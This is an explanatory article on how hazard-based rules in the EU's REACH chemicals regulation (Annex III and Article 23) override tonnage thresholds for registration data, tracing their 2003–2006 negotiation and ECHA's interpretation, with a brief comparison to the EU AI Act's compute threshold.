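# Hazard-based triggers that override volume thresholds in REACH

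## REACH registration, tonnage bands and hazard classes

REACH, Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, is the European Union's main law on chemicals. It entered into force in June 2007. Companies that make or import a substance must find out whether it is dangerous and report what they find. The amount of safety data they must provide depends mostly on tonnage, so a company that makes 2,000 tonnes of a substance a year must provide far more than one that makes two.

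Two REACH rules let a substance's hazard override its tonnage. Annex III requires extra data on certain low-volume substances when there is reason to think they are hazardous. Article 23 set the earliest registration deadline for substances already classified as causing cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction, even at low volume. These rules interest AI policymakers because the EU AI Act has a similar structure. It sets a threshold based on the computation used to train a model, and it lets the European Commission designate models that fall below it.

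### What a registration is

A registration is a dossier on one substance that a company submits, with a fee, to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Under Article 5 ("No data, no market") of the consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2017), nobody may manufacture a substance in the EU or place it on the market there without the registration it needs. Each company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year has its own duty to register, so one common solvent can have many registrants. A producer outside the EU cannot register directly, but it can appoint a representative inside the EU to do so in place of its importers. Polymers, waste and radioactive substances are exempt, as are some substances that pose minimal risk, such as water and nitrogen.

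The dossier covers the substance's identity, uses, classification and labelling, advice on safe use, and summaries of the studies on its properties. According to ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017), a short guide for companies, registrants first collect existing information, then compare it with the standard requirements, and only then fill the gaps, turning to new tests last. They can often fill the gaps without animal testing, for instance with cell-based tests, data on a closely related substance, or a (Q)SAR, a model that predicts a substance's properties from its chemical structure.

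Companies that register the same substance normally submit one joint set of studies through a lead registrant, and each company needs only the information required at its own tonnage. ECHA then checks that every required element is present and issues a registration number. ECHA and the national authorities assess scientific quality later, if at all, because they focus their closer reviews on spot checks and especially problematic areas.

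### Counting the tonnes

REACH tonnage bands are based on the amount of a substance that one legal entity makes or imports in a calendar year. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) explains how to calculate this amount. A company with several plants adds up the output of all of them. An importer who brings in a substance in several mixtures adds up the amount in each mixture. Quantities used in medicines don't count, because REACH exempts that use from registration. A firm that makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide and uses 70 of them in medicines therefore registers 50. Quantities for product research can also be exempt. A firm that makes 11 tonnes, 2 of them for such research, registers 9 and stays in the lowest band.

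For substances with a long history on the market, companies could at first use their average tonnage over the three preceding years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* ended that method on 31 December 2019.

The total places the registrant in one of four bands. Each band keeps the requirements of the bands below it and adds another annex.

| Tonnes a year per registrant | Annexes that apply | What the band adds |
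|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 10 | VII | Physicochemical data, and for many substances basic tests of toxicity to people and the environment |
| 10 to under 100 | VII and VIII | Short-term repeated-dose toxicity, a first screen for reproductive effects, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to under 1,000 | VII to IX | Longer studies, such as 90-day toxicity and effects on the unborn |
| 1,000 or more | VII to X | The most demanding studies, such as effects on fertility and offspring and, in some cases, cancer |

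Registrants send ECHA a proposal to run the studies in Annexes IX and X, rather than running them before registering. A registrant whose volume reaches the next band must immediately inform ECHA which additional information the registrant needs.

The four tonnage bands look likely to stay. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the full revision of REACH it had announced in 2020, as the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. Annex III and the data lists could in principle still change, because the Commission can amend the annexes through a technical procedure that needs no new legislative proposal. Lorusso (2026) writes in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that such amendments remain possible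 but that it is unclear which ones the Commission will pursue.

### Volume as a stand-in for exposure

Hazard is the harm a substance can do. Risk also depends on how much of it reaches people or the environment. A corrosive liquid in a sealed drum is hazardous, but the risk is small until somebody opens the drum.

In a chemical safety assessment, toxicologists use test results to derive a no-effect level, an exposure below which they expect no harm. The registrant estimates the exposure for each use and divides it by the no-effect level. If the result is below 1, the risk counts as controlled. Otherwise, the registrant obtains better data or adds safeguards and repeats the calculation. ECHA says this may take several rounds.

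Regulators can't make that comparison for an untested substance, but they still need a way to decide who must test. Volume is practical because every company already knows it. The preamble to REACH gives two reasons for using it. Recital 34, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2007), describes volume as "an indication of the potential for exposure". Recital 25 concerns cost. The duty to assess a substance applies only above a certain volume so that companies can "carry the associated burden". The recitals cite no evidence for the link between volume and exposure, though it is hard to dispute as a rough average.

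A tonnage rule can still rank individual substances in the wrong order. In an invented example, one company makes 2,000 tonnes a year of a mineral filler, and another imports 4 tonnes a year of an additive that damages fertility. Exposure here is exactly proportional to volume, which is the most favourable assumption for such a rule. Workers take in 2 milligrams of the filler per kilogram of body weight each day, and 0.004 milligrams of the additive. On the same basis, the no-effect level is 100 milligrams for the filler and 0.0005 milligrams for the additive.

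- Filler: 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02, far below the level of concern.
- Additive: 0.004 ÷ 0.0005 = 8, eight times the no-effect level.

The filler is in the top tonnage band and the additive is in the bottom one. Because chemical safety assessment starts at 10 tonnes, the additive's importer has no duty to work out the no-effect level, which would reveal the problem.

High volume also doesn't always mean high exposure in practice. Many chemicals are intermediates, which factories make only to convert into other substances, and may never leave closed equipment. The counting rules allow for this. In an example from ECHA, a company makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance and uses 1,700 as an intermediate under strictly controlled conditions. Only the other 600 tonnes determine how much data the company must submit for its full registration.

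The adjustment is cruder for finished goods. ECHA's guidance gives the example of an importer of three products, each containing 60 tonnes of the same substance. The first product is not meant to release any of it, so the importer doesn't count that product. The other two release 40 and 10 tonnes in normal use, but the importer must count all 120 tonnes they contain. That total falls in the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, while the 50 tonnes released would have fallen in the band from 10 to 100.

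Another gap arises because REACH counts tonnage separately for each registrant. A company's duty to supply data depends on its own tonnage, even though exposure depends on the total amount in circulation. Several importers who each bring in slightly less than a tonne a year do not have to register, however much they import together.

### Hazard classes and phase-in status

The CLP Regulation, (EC) No 1272/2008, defines most of the hazards that can override REACH's volume thresholds. It sets the EU's hazard classes and the labels that go with them. The classes cover physical dangers such as explosivity and flammability, health effects such as skin corrosion, allergy and cancer, and environmental effects such as toxicity to aquatic life. The EU adopts some classifications, known as harmonised classifications, which bind every supplier, and companies assign the rest themselves.

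The three health classes that matter most here are known together as CMR. They cover substances that are carcinogenic (cause cancer), mutagenic (cause genetic damage that offspring can inherit) or toxic to reproduction. Category 1A is for known effects, 1B for presumed effects and 2 for suspected effects. Older documents number these categories differently. Article 23 uses the categories of an earlier law, Directive 67/548/EEC, in which categories 1 and 2 correspond to today's 1A and 1B. A "category 2 carcinogen" in a 2007 text is therefore a presumed carcinogen, although the same term now means a suspected one.

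Annex XIII of REACH sets criteria for two further groups. PBT substances are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, which means they break down slowly, build up in living tissue and do harm there. vPvB substances are very persistent and very bioaccumulative. They cause concern even without proof of toxicity, because they stay in the environment so long that any harm discovered later would be hard to undo.

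When a substance must be registered depends on its history as well as its properties. A phase-in substance is, broadly, one that was already on the EU market before REACH. Most qualify through EINECS, an inventory that in principle contains every substance on the market on 18 September 1981. Companies have had to register newer, non-phase-in substances before making or importing a tonne a year. For phase-in substances, lawmakers spread the deadlines over several years so that the backlog would not overwhelm companies and authorities.

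The last of those deadlines passed in 2018, but phase-in status still affects how much data registrants must submit. For non-phase-in substances, they must submit everything in Annex VII from one tonne a year. For a phase-in substance in the lowest band, they may need to submit only the physicochemical part of Annex VII and any other relevant data they already have. The European Commission kept that option open after 2018 so that companies joining or updating a registration would be treated the same as those that had registered earlier.

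### The two hazard triggers

Under Annex III, a company that makes or imports a phase-in substance at 1 to 10 tonnes a year must submit the full data set, not the reduced one, if evidence suggests that the substance is probably a CMR, PBT or vPvB substance, or that it probably has some other health or environmental hazard and also has widespread uses. A (Q)SAR prediction alone can be enough evidence, as ECHA explains in a paper on its strategy for applying the annex. Article 23 changed the registration deadline but not the data requirements. Companies had to register phase-in substances already classified as CMRs in the old categories 1 or 2 by 30 November 2010, from one tonne a year, whereas most other phase-in substances at such low volumes had until 31 May 2018.

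A deadline that depends on classification brings forward registration only for substances already recognised as dangerous, so it misses dangerous substances that nobody has examined. Annex III can cover those substances because it relies on predictions, but the predictions may be wrong, and then a company pays for tests on something harmless.

Neither rule applies below one tonne a year, and Annex III can't require anything beyond Annex VII, however serious the evidence of hazard. If a model flagged the invented fertility-damaging additive, its importer would have to submit the full Annex VII data set for 4 tonnes, but not a chemical safety report. The registration rules therefore still wouldn't require the importer to calculate the ratio of 8.

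## How the exception for suspected hazards was negotiated

Annex III began as a limit on an exemption. The European Commission's 2003 proposal for REACH contained nothing like it, because companies would have had to submit the full lowest-tier data set for every substance they registered. In 2005, governments and members of the European Parliament decided to exempt most low-volume substances from that requirement. The criteria they wrote for which substances would not be exempt became Annex III. The early deadline for CMRs, by contrast, was in the Commission's proposal from the start.

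### What the Commission proposed

The Commission wanted to close a gap between new and old substances. It explained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (EU Monitor, 2003) that companies already had to test new substances before marketing them in volumes as low as 10 kilograms. They had no such duty for substances on the market by September 1981, which made up more than 99% of the total volume. Authorities could demand tests on an old substance only after proving that it might present a serious risk, which they could almost never do without test results.

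The Commission proposed requiring a basic set of data for all of the about 30,000 old substances sold at one tonne or more a year. The proposal listed these data in its Annex V, which became Annex VII in the final Regulation. A company making 3 tonnes a year of an old dye would have had to submit all the data, even if no one suspected the dye was harmful.

The Commission had already reduced the tests required at 1 to 10 tonnes and dropped the chemical safety report for that band after complaints about costs in a mid-2003 public consultation on a draft. The complaints came from industry, some member states and many trading partners, and especially concerned low-volume chemicals and small firms. The Commission also promised to review the band's data requirements six years after setting up the new agency, taking account of progress in (Q)SARs and cell-based tests. Its own scientific committee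 on toxicity worried instead that the planned animal tests would yield too little information, but the Commission added no tests, citing public pressure to limit animal testing.

In the 2003 text, then, hazard made no difference to the data a company owed at this tonnage. It did affect the timetable. EVISA (2005), a network for analytical chemists, summarised the proposed deadlines, which ran from the law's entry into force:

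- Year 3: substances at 1,000 tonnes or more, and CMRs from one tonne.
- Year 6: substances at 100 to 1,000 tonnes.
- Year 11: substances at 1 to 100 tonnes.

The CMR deadline survived the negotiations. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, both kept it in their 2005 texts.

### The case for relief

Malta and Slovenia circulated a paper on low-volume substances in March 2005 and draft legal text in April. Censu Galea, Malta's competitiveness minister, described the campaign in The Malta Independent's *New EU Chemicals legislation* (2005). About 20,000 of the 30,000 substances covered by the Commission's proposal fell in the lowest volume band, and Malta had concluded that registering them was the proposal's main problem. Testing costs that are trivial for a product sold by the thousand tonnes can exceed the profit on one sold by the tonne, so a company may stop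 selling the low-volume product.

The Luxembourg Presidency's *Workshop on REACH* (2005), a report on a meeting held that May, describes how the plan would have worked. Companies would first submit whatever information they held, along with some basic physicochemical data and a tick-box description of exposure. The new agency would then use simple criteria to identify substances that needed more data, and would revise the criteria as information came in. Malta and Slovenia argued that low-volume substances deserved different treatment because they were often specialty chemicals with few uses and, in many cases, limited exposure.

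Galea cited preliminary estimates that the plan would save European industry €120 million to €150 million, or €6,000 to €7,500 per substance. The minister put the direct cost of REACH at €3 billion to €5 billion, so the saving would be at most 5% of it. Another estimate was that 57% of substances in the band would be vulnerable to withdrawal for economic reasons under the Commission's proposal, compared with 13% under the Maltese-Slovenian plan.

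The studies discussed at the Luxembourg workshop support part of this. They found that substances below 100 tonnes were the most likely to become unprofitable and that small firms had more difficulty passing testing costs on to customers, but they found little evidence that suppliers would withdraw substances critical to their customers. These findings are consistent with Galea's figures if customers could replace most of the vulnerable substances, but Galea's article doesn't explain how the 57% was calculated.

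Some workshop participants asked whether the plan was consistent with a main aim of REACH, to gather a basic set of information on every substance above one tonne. Others worried about the agency's workload. The hardest objection to answer was that existing information might be too thin to set priorities. The Commission had proposed REACH because so little was known about old substances, yet the plan relied on that knowledge to decide which of them to investigate.

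### The first draft of Annex III

The UK took over the Council Presidency in July 2005 and Agence Europe's *British EU Presidency tables compromise on REACH hoping to reconcile different interests* (2005) reported its compromise text on 13 September. In that text, the UK Presidency's *REACH*, a company with 1 to 10 tonnes of a substance would owe the full data set only if the substance met at least one of three criteria:

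- No information was available on its effects on health or the environment.
- There was some indication, for example from a (Q)SAR, that it was likely to be a CMR in the old categories 1 or 2, a PBT or a vPvB.
- It had dispersive or diffuse uses, particularly in consumer articles.

For any other substance in the band, the company would submit only the information it already had. The criteria were listed in a new Annex Ic, which later became Annex III.

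This draft dealt with two of the workshop's objections. Companies would apply the criteria themselves before registering, so the agency would not have to screen about 20,000 substances. The first criterion made a complete lack of data a reason to test.

Negotiators dropped that criterion. Under the adopted Annex III, a company with no data on a substance's effects can still use the reduced data set, provided nothing else suggests a hazard. Negotiators also weakened the third criterion, so widespread use now counts only if the substance is also probably hazardous. These changes made the exception considerably narrower than in the first draft.

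In exchange, the UK text also added acute toxicity, biodegradation and toxicity to algae to the full data set, on the reasoning that the set would now apply to only a limited number of substances. Lena Ek, who was handling the proposal for Parliament's industry committee, had suggested the same three additions in May. A flagged substance would thus need somewhat more data than under the 2003 proposal, because of the longer list rather than the criteria. This was the only way the bargain made things harder for suspected hazards.

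Ministers discussed the text on 11 October. In its summing-up, the Presidency noted broad support for a targeted approach (European Parliament, *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH); European Chemicals Agency*, 2005). A significant number of delegations wanted the registrant to determine whether further data were required, though the agency could help. Some wanted the relief to cover existing substances only.

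### The compromise in Parliament

Parliament's industry and internal market committees also backed simplified registration for substances at 1 to 10 tonnes and at 10 to 100 tonnes, according to Agence Europe's *Industry and internal market committee call for simplified registration procedure*. The environment committee voted on 4 October to lower the requirements at 1 to 10 tonnes. In *REACH* (2005), the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS attributed that vote to pressure from the chemical industry. Galea counted the committees' positions as a success for the Maltese and Slovenian arguments.

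Hartmut Nassauer, a centre-right MEP handling the REACH proposal for the internal market committee, had first proposed a more radical plan in which companies would submit a core set of data for every substance, whatever its tonnage, and the agency would then set priorities for registration according to risk. Some participants at the Luxembourg workshop thought this would undo the principle that industry is responsible for its own substances. Others feared that it would delay the registration of CMRs or require more data on low-volume substances earlier.

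Nassauer then reached a compromise with Guido Sacconi, the Socialist who led for the environment committee, that kept tonnage as the basis of registration. Their *Key Points of the Compromise on Registration of Substances (REACH)* required physicochemical data for every substance at 1 to 10 tonnes, plus any available information relevant to assessing its risks. The UK's September text had no such minimum. Companies would have to provide the full data set if a substance met risk-based screening criteria, such as exposure of consumers or professional users. If existing data or a (Q)SAR suggested that a substance was a CMR or PBT, they would also have to provide a chemical safety report, which the Commission had proposed requiring only from 10 tonnes.

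The compromise went further for the next band up, 10 to 100 tonnes. It deleted a screening test for reproductive toxicity, priced in the compromise at about €50,000, and moved a €70,000 developmental study to a higher tonnage. Each saving is several times the average saving per substance that Galea claimed for the lowest band.

Parliament adopted its first-reading position on 17 November 2005. Article 13 of the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2005) required registrants in the lowest volume band to submit physicochemical data and other available information. They had to submit the full data set if the substance met a screening criterion or was not a phase-in substance, so the reduced requirement applied only to old substances. Directive 67/548/EEC already required tests on new substances at far lower volumes, and extending the reduced requirement to them would have weakened existing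 requirements further.

The text was inconsistent about when a safety assessment was required. Article 13 required one at this tonnage for substances that met the first screening criterion, while Article 15 required one for every substance subject to registration.

An Irish minister told parliament that the lower requirements were meant to minimise the risk of companies withdrawing these "vulnerable substances" (Oireachtas, 2005). The minister described the whole package as a way to target resources at the substances of highest concern.

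### What the Council accepted and refused

The Commission accepted Parliament's registration package, which the three main political groups had co-signed. By 8 December most governments supported the targeted approach as well, chiefly as a way to cut costs for small and medium-sized firms. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) lists the disagreements that remained:

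- Ireland and Latvia opposed requiring the full data set for every non-phase-in substance.
- Denmark and Sweden wanted the full data set wherever companies anticipated widespread exposure.
- Germany preferred to leave the criteria to a later committee procedure.
- Portugal wanted clarification that the agency would supply electronic tools such as (Q)SARs.

Most delegations backed the Presidency on the first three points. New substances kept the full requirement, widespread exposure alone was still not sufficient, and the criteria went into the Regulation itself. Portugal made the practical point that a small importer can't be expected to produce a prediction without a model.

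The Presidency also proposed to treat every substance listed in EINECS as a phase-in substance. Its September text had required documentary evidence that the substance had been made or imported during the previous 15 years. Because the relief depended on phase-in status, the change let more substances qualify for it.

Ministers reached political agreement on 13 December 2005. A recital in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) explains the tonnage bands. It limits new toxicity data at 1 to 10 tonnes to "priority substances" to "reduce the possible impact on low volume substances". It also calls for incentives to encourage companies to provide the data for other substances in this band.

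In the formal position it adopted on 27 June 2006, the Council rejected Parliament's demand for a safety assessment of every registered substance, according to the European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH); European Chemicals Agency* (2006). The Council considered the risk from exposure generally low and the burden on small firms too great. As a safeguard, it added a requirement that the agency check at least 5% of dossiers for compliance, with low-volume dossiers that lacked the full data set among its priorities.

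### How aquatic toxicity joined the first deadline

The 2003 proposal gave early deadlines to CMRs but not to PBT or vPvB substances. The UK text of September 2005 brought potential PBTs and vPvBs into the first phase of registration at volumes over 100 tonnes. It identified them by an existing classification, R50/53, which Directive 67/548/EEC gave to substances that are very toxic to aquatic organisms and may cause long-term harm in the aquatic environment.

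The R50/53 classification was an imperfect proxy for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances and very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) ones. A vPvB substance need not be toxic, so some of the substances the negotiators had in mind would not have carried the classification. However, a company could look up the classification, whereas establishing that a substance was a PBT could require data that registration was supposed to produce.

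Nassauer and Sacconi proposed that companies register R50/53 substances within three years above 100 tonnes and within six years above one tonne. Parliament adopted both deadlines. A company with 150 tonnes would have had to register by year 3 instead of year 6, and one with 5 tonnes by year 6 instead of year 11. The final Regulation kept only the three-year deadline for R50/53 substances above 100 tonnes, whereas CMRs had to meet that deadline from one tonne.

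### Reactions to the agreement

*Political agreement on new EU chemical legislation*, from the Commission's research news service CORDIS, reported that the compromise would cut the number of chemicals needing tests from 30,000 to about 12,500. If the 17,500 substances that no longer needed tests were all among the 20,000 in the lowest volume band, about 2,500 in that band, or one in eight, would still have needed them.

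Industry federations partly welcomed the agreement. Agence Europe's *Council's political agreement on REACH welcomed by industry but slammed by health* (2005) reported that UNICE, the European employers' organisation, said it went halfway to the fully risk-based system it wanted, noting that ministers had applied the risk-based approach only to data on low-volume substances. Nassauer still found the tests at 10 to 100 tonnes excessive. Eurochambres, which represents chambers of commerce, welcomed the lighter requirements and described low-volume chemicals as an insignificant risk to health and the environment. That claim is stronger than anything Malta and Slovenia had argued, and low tonnage alone can't establish that a chemical's risk is insignificant.

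UEAPME, which represented small firms, thought compulsory sharing of all test data would do most to keep those firms' costs down. The Council required companies to share animal tests, but other tests only on request. It also let companies opt out of joint submissions that would be disproportionately expensive or expose commercially sensitive information.

The Greens called the agreement "merry Xmas for the chemical industry" and said ministers had cut data requirements most drastically at 1 to 10 tonnes. Marie-Anne Isler-Beguin, a French Green member, warned that thousands of toxic chemicals could stay on the market with almost no information about their properties. The Commission welcomed the agreement. Günter Verheugen, the industry commissioner, said it made REACH more workable and reduced the burden on smaller companies. Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner, called it a marked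 improvement in protection. Dimas was right compared with the old law, under which most existing substances had no data requirement at all. But the Greens were comparing the agreement with the 2003 proposal, which would have required toxicity tests that the agreement dropped for most low-volume substances.

A coalition of environmental, health, women's and consumer groups also objected to the reduced data requirements. But at second reading, it urged Parliament to hold firm on the mandatory replacement of hazardous chemicals with safer alternatives, which the Council had rejected. Parliament and the Council already agreed on the data required for low-volume chemicals.

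## The Annex III tests and who must show what

The relief for low-volume substances takes up two points of Article 12(1) and one short annex. Article 12(1), in EUR-Lex's consolidated text, opens with a duty that applies at every tonnage. The dossier must contain all physicochemical, toxicological and ecotoxicological information that is relevant and available to the registrant. The points that follow set minimums:

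- Point (a) sets the full data set as the minimum for every non-phase-in substance, and for any phase-in substance that meets at least one of the two criteria in Annex III.
- Point (b) sets a lower minimum, the physicochemical part of Annex VII, for phase-in substances that meet neither criterion.

Neither point has an upper tonnage limit, but both stop mattering at 10 tonnes, when every substance needs the full data set anyway.

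A company that relies on point (b) can skip new toxicity tests, but the opening duty still requires it to submit the results it already has. ECHA's guide *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) includes the example of a pigment maker that already has a negative skin irritation test. The maker qualifies for the reduced data set but must still submit that result.

### The rule as logic

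Annex III contains two tests. Its current wording comes from *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) and has applied since January 2020.

Point (a) covers severe hazards. A substance falls under it if (Q)SARs or other evidence predict that it is likely to meet the criteria for a CMR in category 1A or 1B, or the Annex XIII criteria for a PBT or vPvB.

To meet point (b), a substance must have dispersive or diffuse uses, and the evidence must indicate that it is likely to meet the criteria for any health or environmental hazard class under CLP.

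Together with Article 12(1), that gives the following rule for a substance at 1 to 10 tonnes:

> Full data set = non-phase-in OR likely severe hazard OR (dispersive use AND any likely health or environmental hazard)

A company gets the relief only if its substance is phase-in, has no likely severe hazard, and either stays contained or has no likely hazard at all.

A prediction of CMR category 2, which CLP calls "suspected", doesn't meet the severe-hazard test. If the invented additive from earlier, imported at 4 tonnes a year, is a phase-in substance and a model predicts category 1B for reproductive toxicity, the importer must submit the full data set wherever the additive is used. If the model predicts category 2 and the importer sells only to one factory with closed equipment, the importer must submit only physicochemical data and any other information it already has.

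Physical hazards such as flammability count towards neither test. Little depends on this, because every registrant has to provide the physicochemical data anyway.

The 2018 amendment also added a clause on nanoforms to the hazard-and-use test. A nanoform is, broadly, a form of a substance in which at least half the particles measure 1 to 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. A substance with nanoforms now meets the hazard part of the test unless those nanoforms dissolve in biological and environmental media. The Commission explained that (Q)SARs and similar tools could not yet identify which nanoforms most needed testing, so it used insolubility in place of signs of toxicity. The clause is awkwardly drafted, but its position suggests that the substance must still have dispersive uses.

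### "Likely" and "predicted"

REACH does not specify how probable "likely" is. In its registration guidance, ECHA sets a lower bar than the ordinary English meaning, which is something like "more probable than not". A substance falls outside the severe-hazard test only if there is "no indication" of the properties in question, and ECHA interprets the hazard-and-use test the same way.

The 2017 scenarios show how little evidence can count as an indication. In one, a company's customers have complained that workers get red skin when they handle the substance without gloves. In another, a publication reports harm to aquatic organisms, but ECHA describes the study as not well reported. In a third, the substance closely resembles one that ECHA has flagged as a possible CMR. ECHA concludes in all three cases that the company must submit the full data set, although in the first two this is partly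 because the substance has widespread uses.

"Predicted" also covers more than computer modelling. The annex accepts (Q)SARs "or other evidence", so an old animal test, a comparison with a related chemical or experience on the factory floor can count.

A company could argue that ECHA has stretched the text. Annex III refers to the CLP criteria, and some red skin among workers without gloves doesn't make it probable that a substance meets those for skin irritation. ECHA's guidance also carries a notice that only the Regulation is authoritative. Still, the low bar suits the purpose of the rule. The full data set is meant to show whether a substance is hazardous, and requiring it only when the answer was already fairly clear would order the tests where they were least needed. The bar is also less harsh than it looks, because a company can counter an indication with better evidence.

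### "Dispersive or diffuse use"

ECHA explains this phrase by listing the uses that count:

- use by consumers
- use by professional workers outside industrial sites
- use in articles, unless the articles stay at industrial sites
- use at industrial sites, unless it is limited to a few sites and takes place under rigorous containment

The last item makes the category very wide. A substance used only in industry still has dispersive uses if twenty factories handle it, or if two factories handle it in open tanks. ECHA's registration guidance gives fewer than five as an example of "a few" sites, in a passage on how companies can show that a substance is a low priority for regulators.

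The quantity that reaches users does not affect whether a use counts as widespread. In the red-skin scenario, the company sells to a distributor that supplies professionals in small quantities, and ECHA treats this as widespread use. The pigment in the earlier example also counts, because an industrial customer puts it in a coating on a consumer article. Annex III mentions consumer mixtures and articles after the word "particularly", so these are the main examples, and other uses can also qualify.

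A registrant who claims that a substance has no dispersive uses must leave the dossier's fields for consumer, widespread professional and service-life uses empty and advise against those uses. The registrant must also describe the conditions, such as closed equipment, that keep exposure and releases insignificant. The other exposure information for this tonnage band is thin and consists mostly of categories. reachonline.eu's *Information on Exposure for Substances Registered in Quantities Between 1 and 10* lists them: whether the use is industrial, professional or by consumers, whether it takes place in a closed system, by which routes people and the environment may be exposed, and whether exposure is accidental, occasional or continuous. None of these entries is a measured or estimated dose, so an official can tell from them that a use is supposed to be contained, but not how well the containment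 works.

### Why severe hazards need no use condition

Annex III gives no reason for treating the two groups of hazards differently. For PBT and vPvB substances, the Commission gave one much later, in the preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023). Concentrations of these substances in the environment don't readily fall when emissions do, and the long-term effects are hard to predict. Containment is a weak safeguard against these substances because a single failure can have consequences for decades.

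A similar argument covers CMRs. Cancer can appear decades after exposure, too late for better ventilation to prevent it, and nobody can undo a birth defect. If a skin irritant escapes containment, people usually notice quickly and their skin usually heals, so it is reasonable to ask, before ordering tests, whether anyone outside a closed plant will touch the substance.

The use condition is also needed for a practical reason: the hazard-and-use test covers any health or environmental hazard class, including mild ones such as skin irritation. Without the condition, the test would cover so many substances that little of the relief would remain.

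The dividing line doesn't quite follow severity, though. Substances classified under CLP for acute toxicity fall under the hazard-and-use test, even in the highest category, which covers substances that can kill in very small doses. A company with 5 tonnes of a phase-in substance that is probably lethal if swallowed, used in sealed equipment at two sites, owes no new toxicity data. The severe-hazard test is better understood as a list of delayed or irreversible harms than as a list of the most dangerous substances.

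### ECHA's decision scheme

The 2017 guide sets this out as a flowchart. The company first checks whether it already holds all the information in Annex VII. If it doesn't, it checks whether the substance, or any constituent, impurity or additive in it, is on ECHA's inventory of substances likely to meet the criteria. If it is, the company can accept the indications or, if it has information that justifies setting them aside, gather its own evidence. A company whose substance isn't listed must still apply both tests, using existing registrations, classification notifications, experimental data and alternatives such as (Q)SARs. The flowchart also covers the registration fee, which REACH waives for companies that submit the full data set voluntarily.

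ECHA follows the flowchart with eleven scenarios. The table shows how five of them come out.

| Substance | Likely severe hazard? | Dispersive use? | Other likely hazard? | Data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient of a hobby glue, no hazard signal | No | Yes | No | Reduced |
| Suspected carcinogen cleared by data, contained use | No | No | No | Reduced |
| Suspected carcinogen cleared by data, consumer use, expected environmental effect | No | Yes | Yes | Full |
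| Substance in a consumer article, likely to need classification | No | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Suspected carcinogen confirmed by data | Yes | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Full |

Consumers use the hobby glue, so its ingredient meets the use part of the hazard-and-use test. The substance isn't on the inventory, and the company's search turns up no reason to classify it and no hint that it persists or accumulates. It therefore meets only half the test, and the company can submit the reduced data set. ECHA doesn't ask whether the search found nothing because tests showed no harm or because nobody ever tested the substance.

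One substance is on the inventory because of indications that it may cause cancer. The company has data showing that it doesn't, and that it is neither a PBT nor a vPvB. The substance has no dispersive uses and shows no signs of other hazards, so the company can submit the reduced data set.

Refuting a suspicion that a substance causes cancer is difficult. ECHA doesn't specify what data would be enough. The full data set doesn't include a cancer study, so a company that used one to refute the suspicion would need far better evidence than the full data set would have provided. Cheaper evidence, such as a negative test for genetic damage, wouldn't rule out that the substance causes cancer in some other way. Most small importers of a flagged substance will find it simpler to submit the full data set than to argue.

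In a variant of this scenario, the company again has data that rule out carcinogenicity, but consumers use the substance and the company expects to classify it for an environmental effect. The company must then submit the full data set, because the carcinogenicity data address only the severe-hazard test, not the test based on consumer use and expected classification.

A company can't assume that a substance is exempt from the full data requirements because it isn't on the inventory. The company must still submit the full data set if consumers use an article containing the substance and the company knows, from experience or from comparison with another substance, that it may need a health or environmental classification. Of the seven scenarios in which ECHA requires full data, five involve substances that aren't on the inventory.

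### Whether the rule reverses the burden of proof

REACH can seem to reverse the old law, which put the burden of proof on the authorities. Article 1(3) makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm. In its strategy paper on Annex III, ECHA applies this principle to the low-volume relief, describing it as open to registrants who "can demonstrate" that their substance meets none of the criteria.

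Before claiming the relief, the registrant should check public registrations, classification notifications, regulatory and experimental data, ECHA's inventory, predictions from models and related substances, and what its customers and its own marketing staff know about how people use the substance. It then gives its reasons in section 14 of its dossier in IUCLID, the software companies use to prepare registrations. ECHA planned a template for this section with a step-by-step checklist and space for explanations and supporting documents. The company must also record the information available, the checks it made and how it reached its conclusion, and keep that record for inspectors. ECHA admits that this work takes a lot of resources and considerable expertise in interpreting (Q)SARs, which small firms may not have. It wanted to help them avoid mistakes such as relying on a model that didn't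 suit their substance.

But the burden of proof also determines who loses when there is no evidence either way. For a new substance, the company has to run the tests, so a lack of evidence counts against it. The same is true of a widely used substance with nanoforms, unless the company can show that the nanoforms dissolve. For an ordinary phase-in substance, such as the glue ingredient, the company does not have to run the tests if evidence is lacking.

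Annex III reverses the burden of proof only after some sign of hazard appears. The company must then rebut that sign or supply the data. This is a large change from the old law, since a customer's complaint can now be enough to require tests, but it falls well short of the Commission's 2003 proposal.

The company also applies the tests itself, without asking ECHA for permission, and it saves money if it finds no hazard. This conflict of interest is fairly well constrained when the evidence is public. A company whose substance is on the inventory has to explain in its dossier why it set the indications aside, and ECHA can compare the explanation with its own information. A company also can't easily overlook a hazard that a larger competitor has reported in a registration of the same substance.

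An inspector who reads section 14 cannot see private evidence that the company left out, such as the complaints about red skin, which may exist only in the company's own correspondence. The rule also discourages companies from running toxicity tests. They have nothing to report if they never test, but any result they obtain becomes available information that they must submit, and a bad result can make them lose the relief.

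Outside checks are limited too. ECHA's staff manually check parts of each incoming dossier, but only for completeness. The reasoning is tested by national inspectors and in compliance checks, which are required for only 5% of dossiers.

### The relief after 2018

The relief still applies even though the transitional scheme for phase-in substances has ended, because under Article 2 of the European Commission's 2019 implementing regulation, the end of the scheme does not affect Article 12(1)(b).

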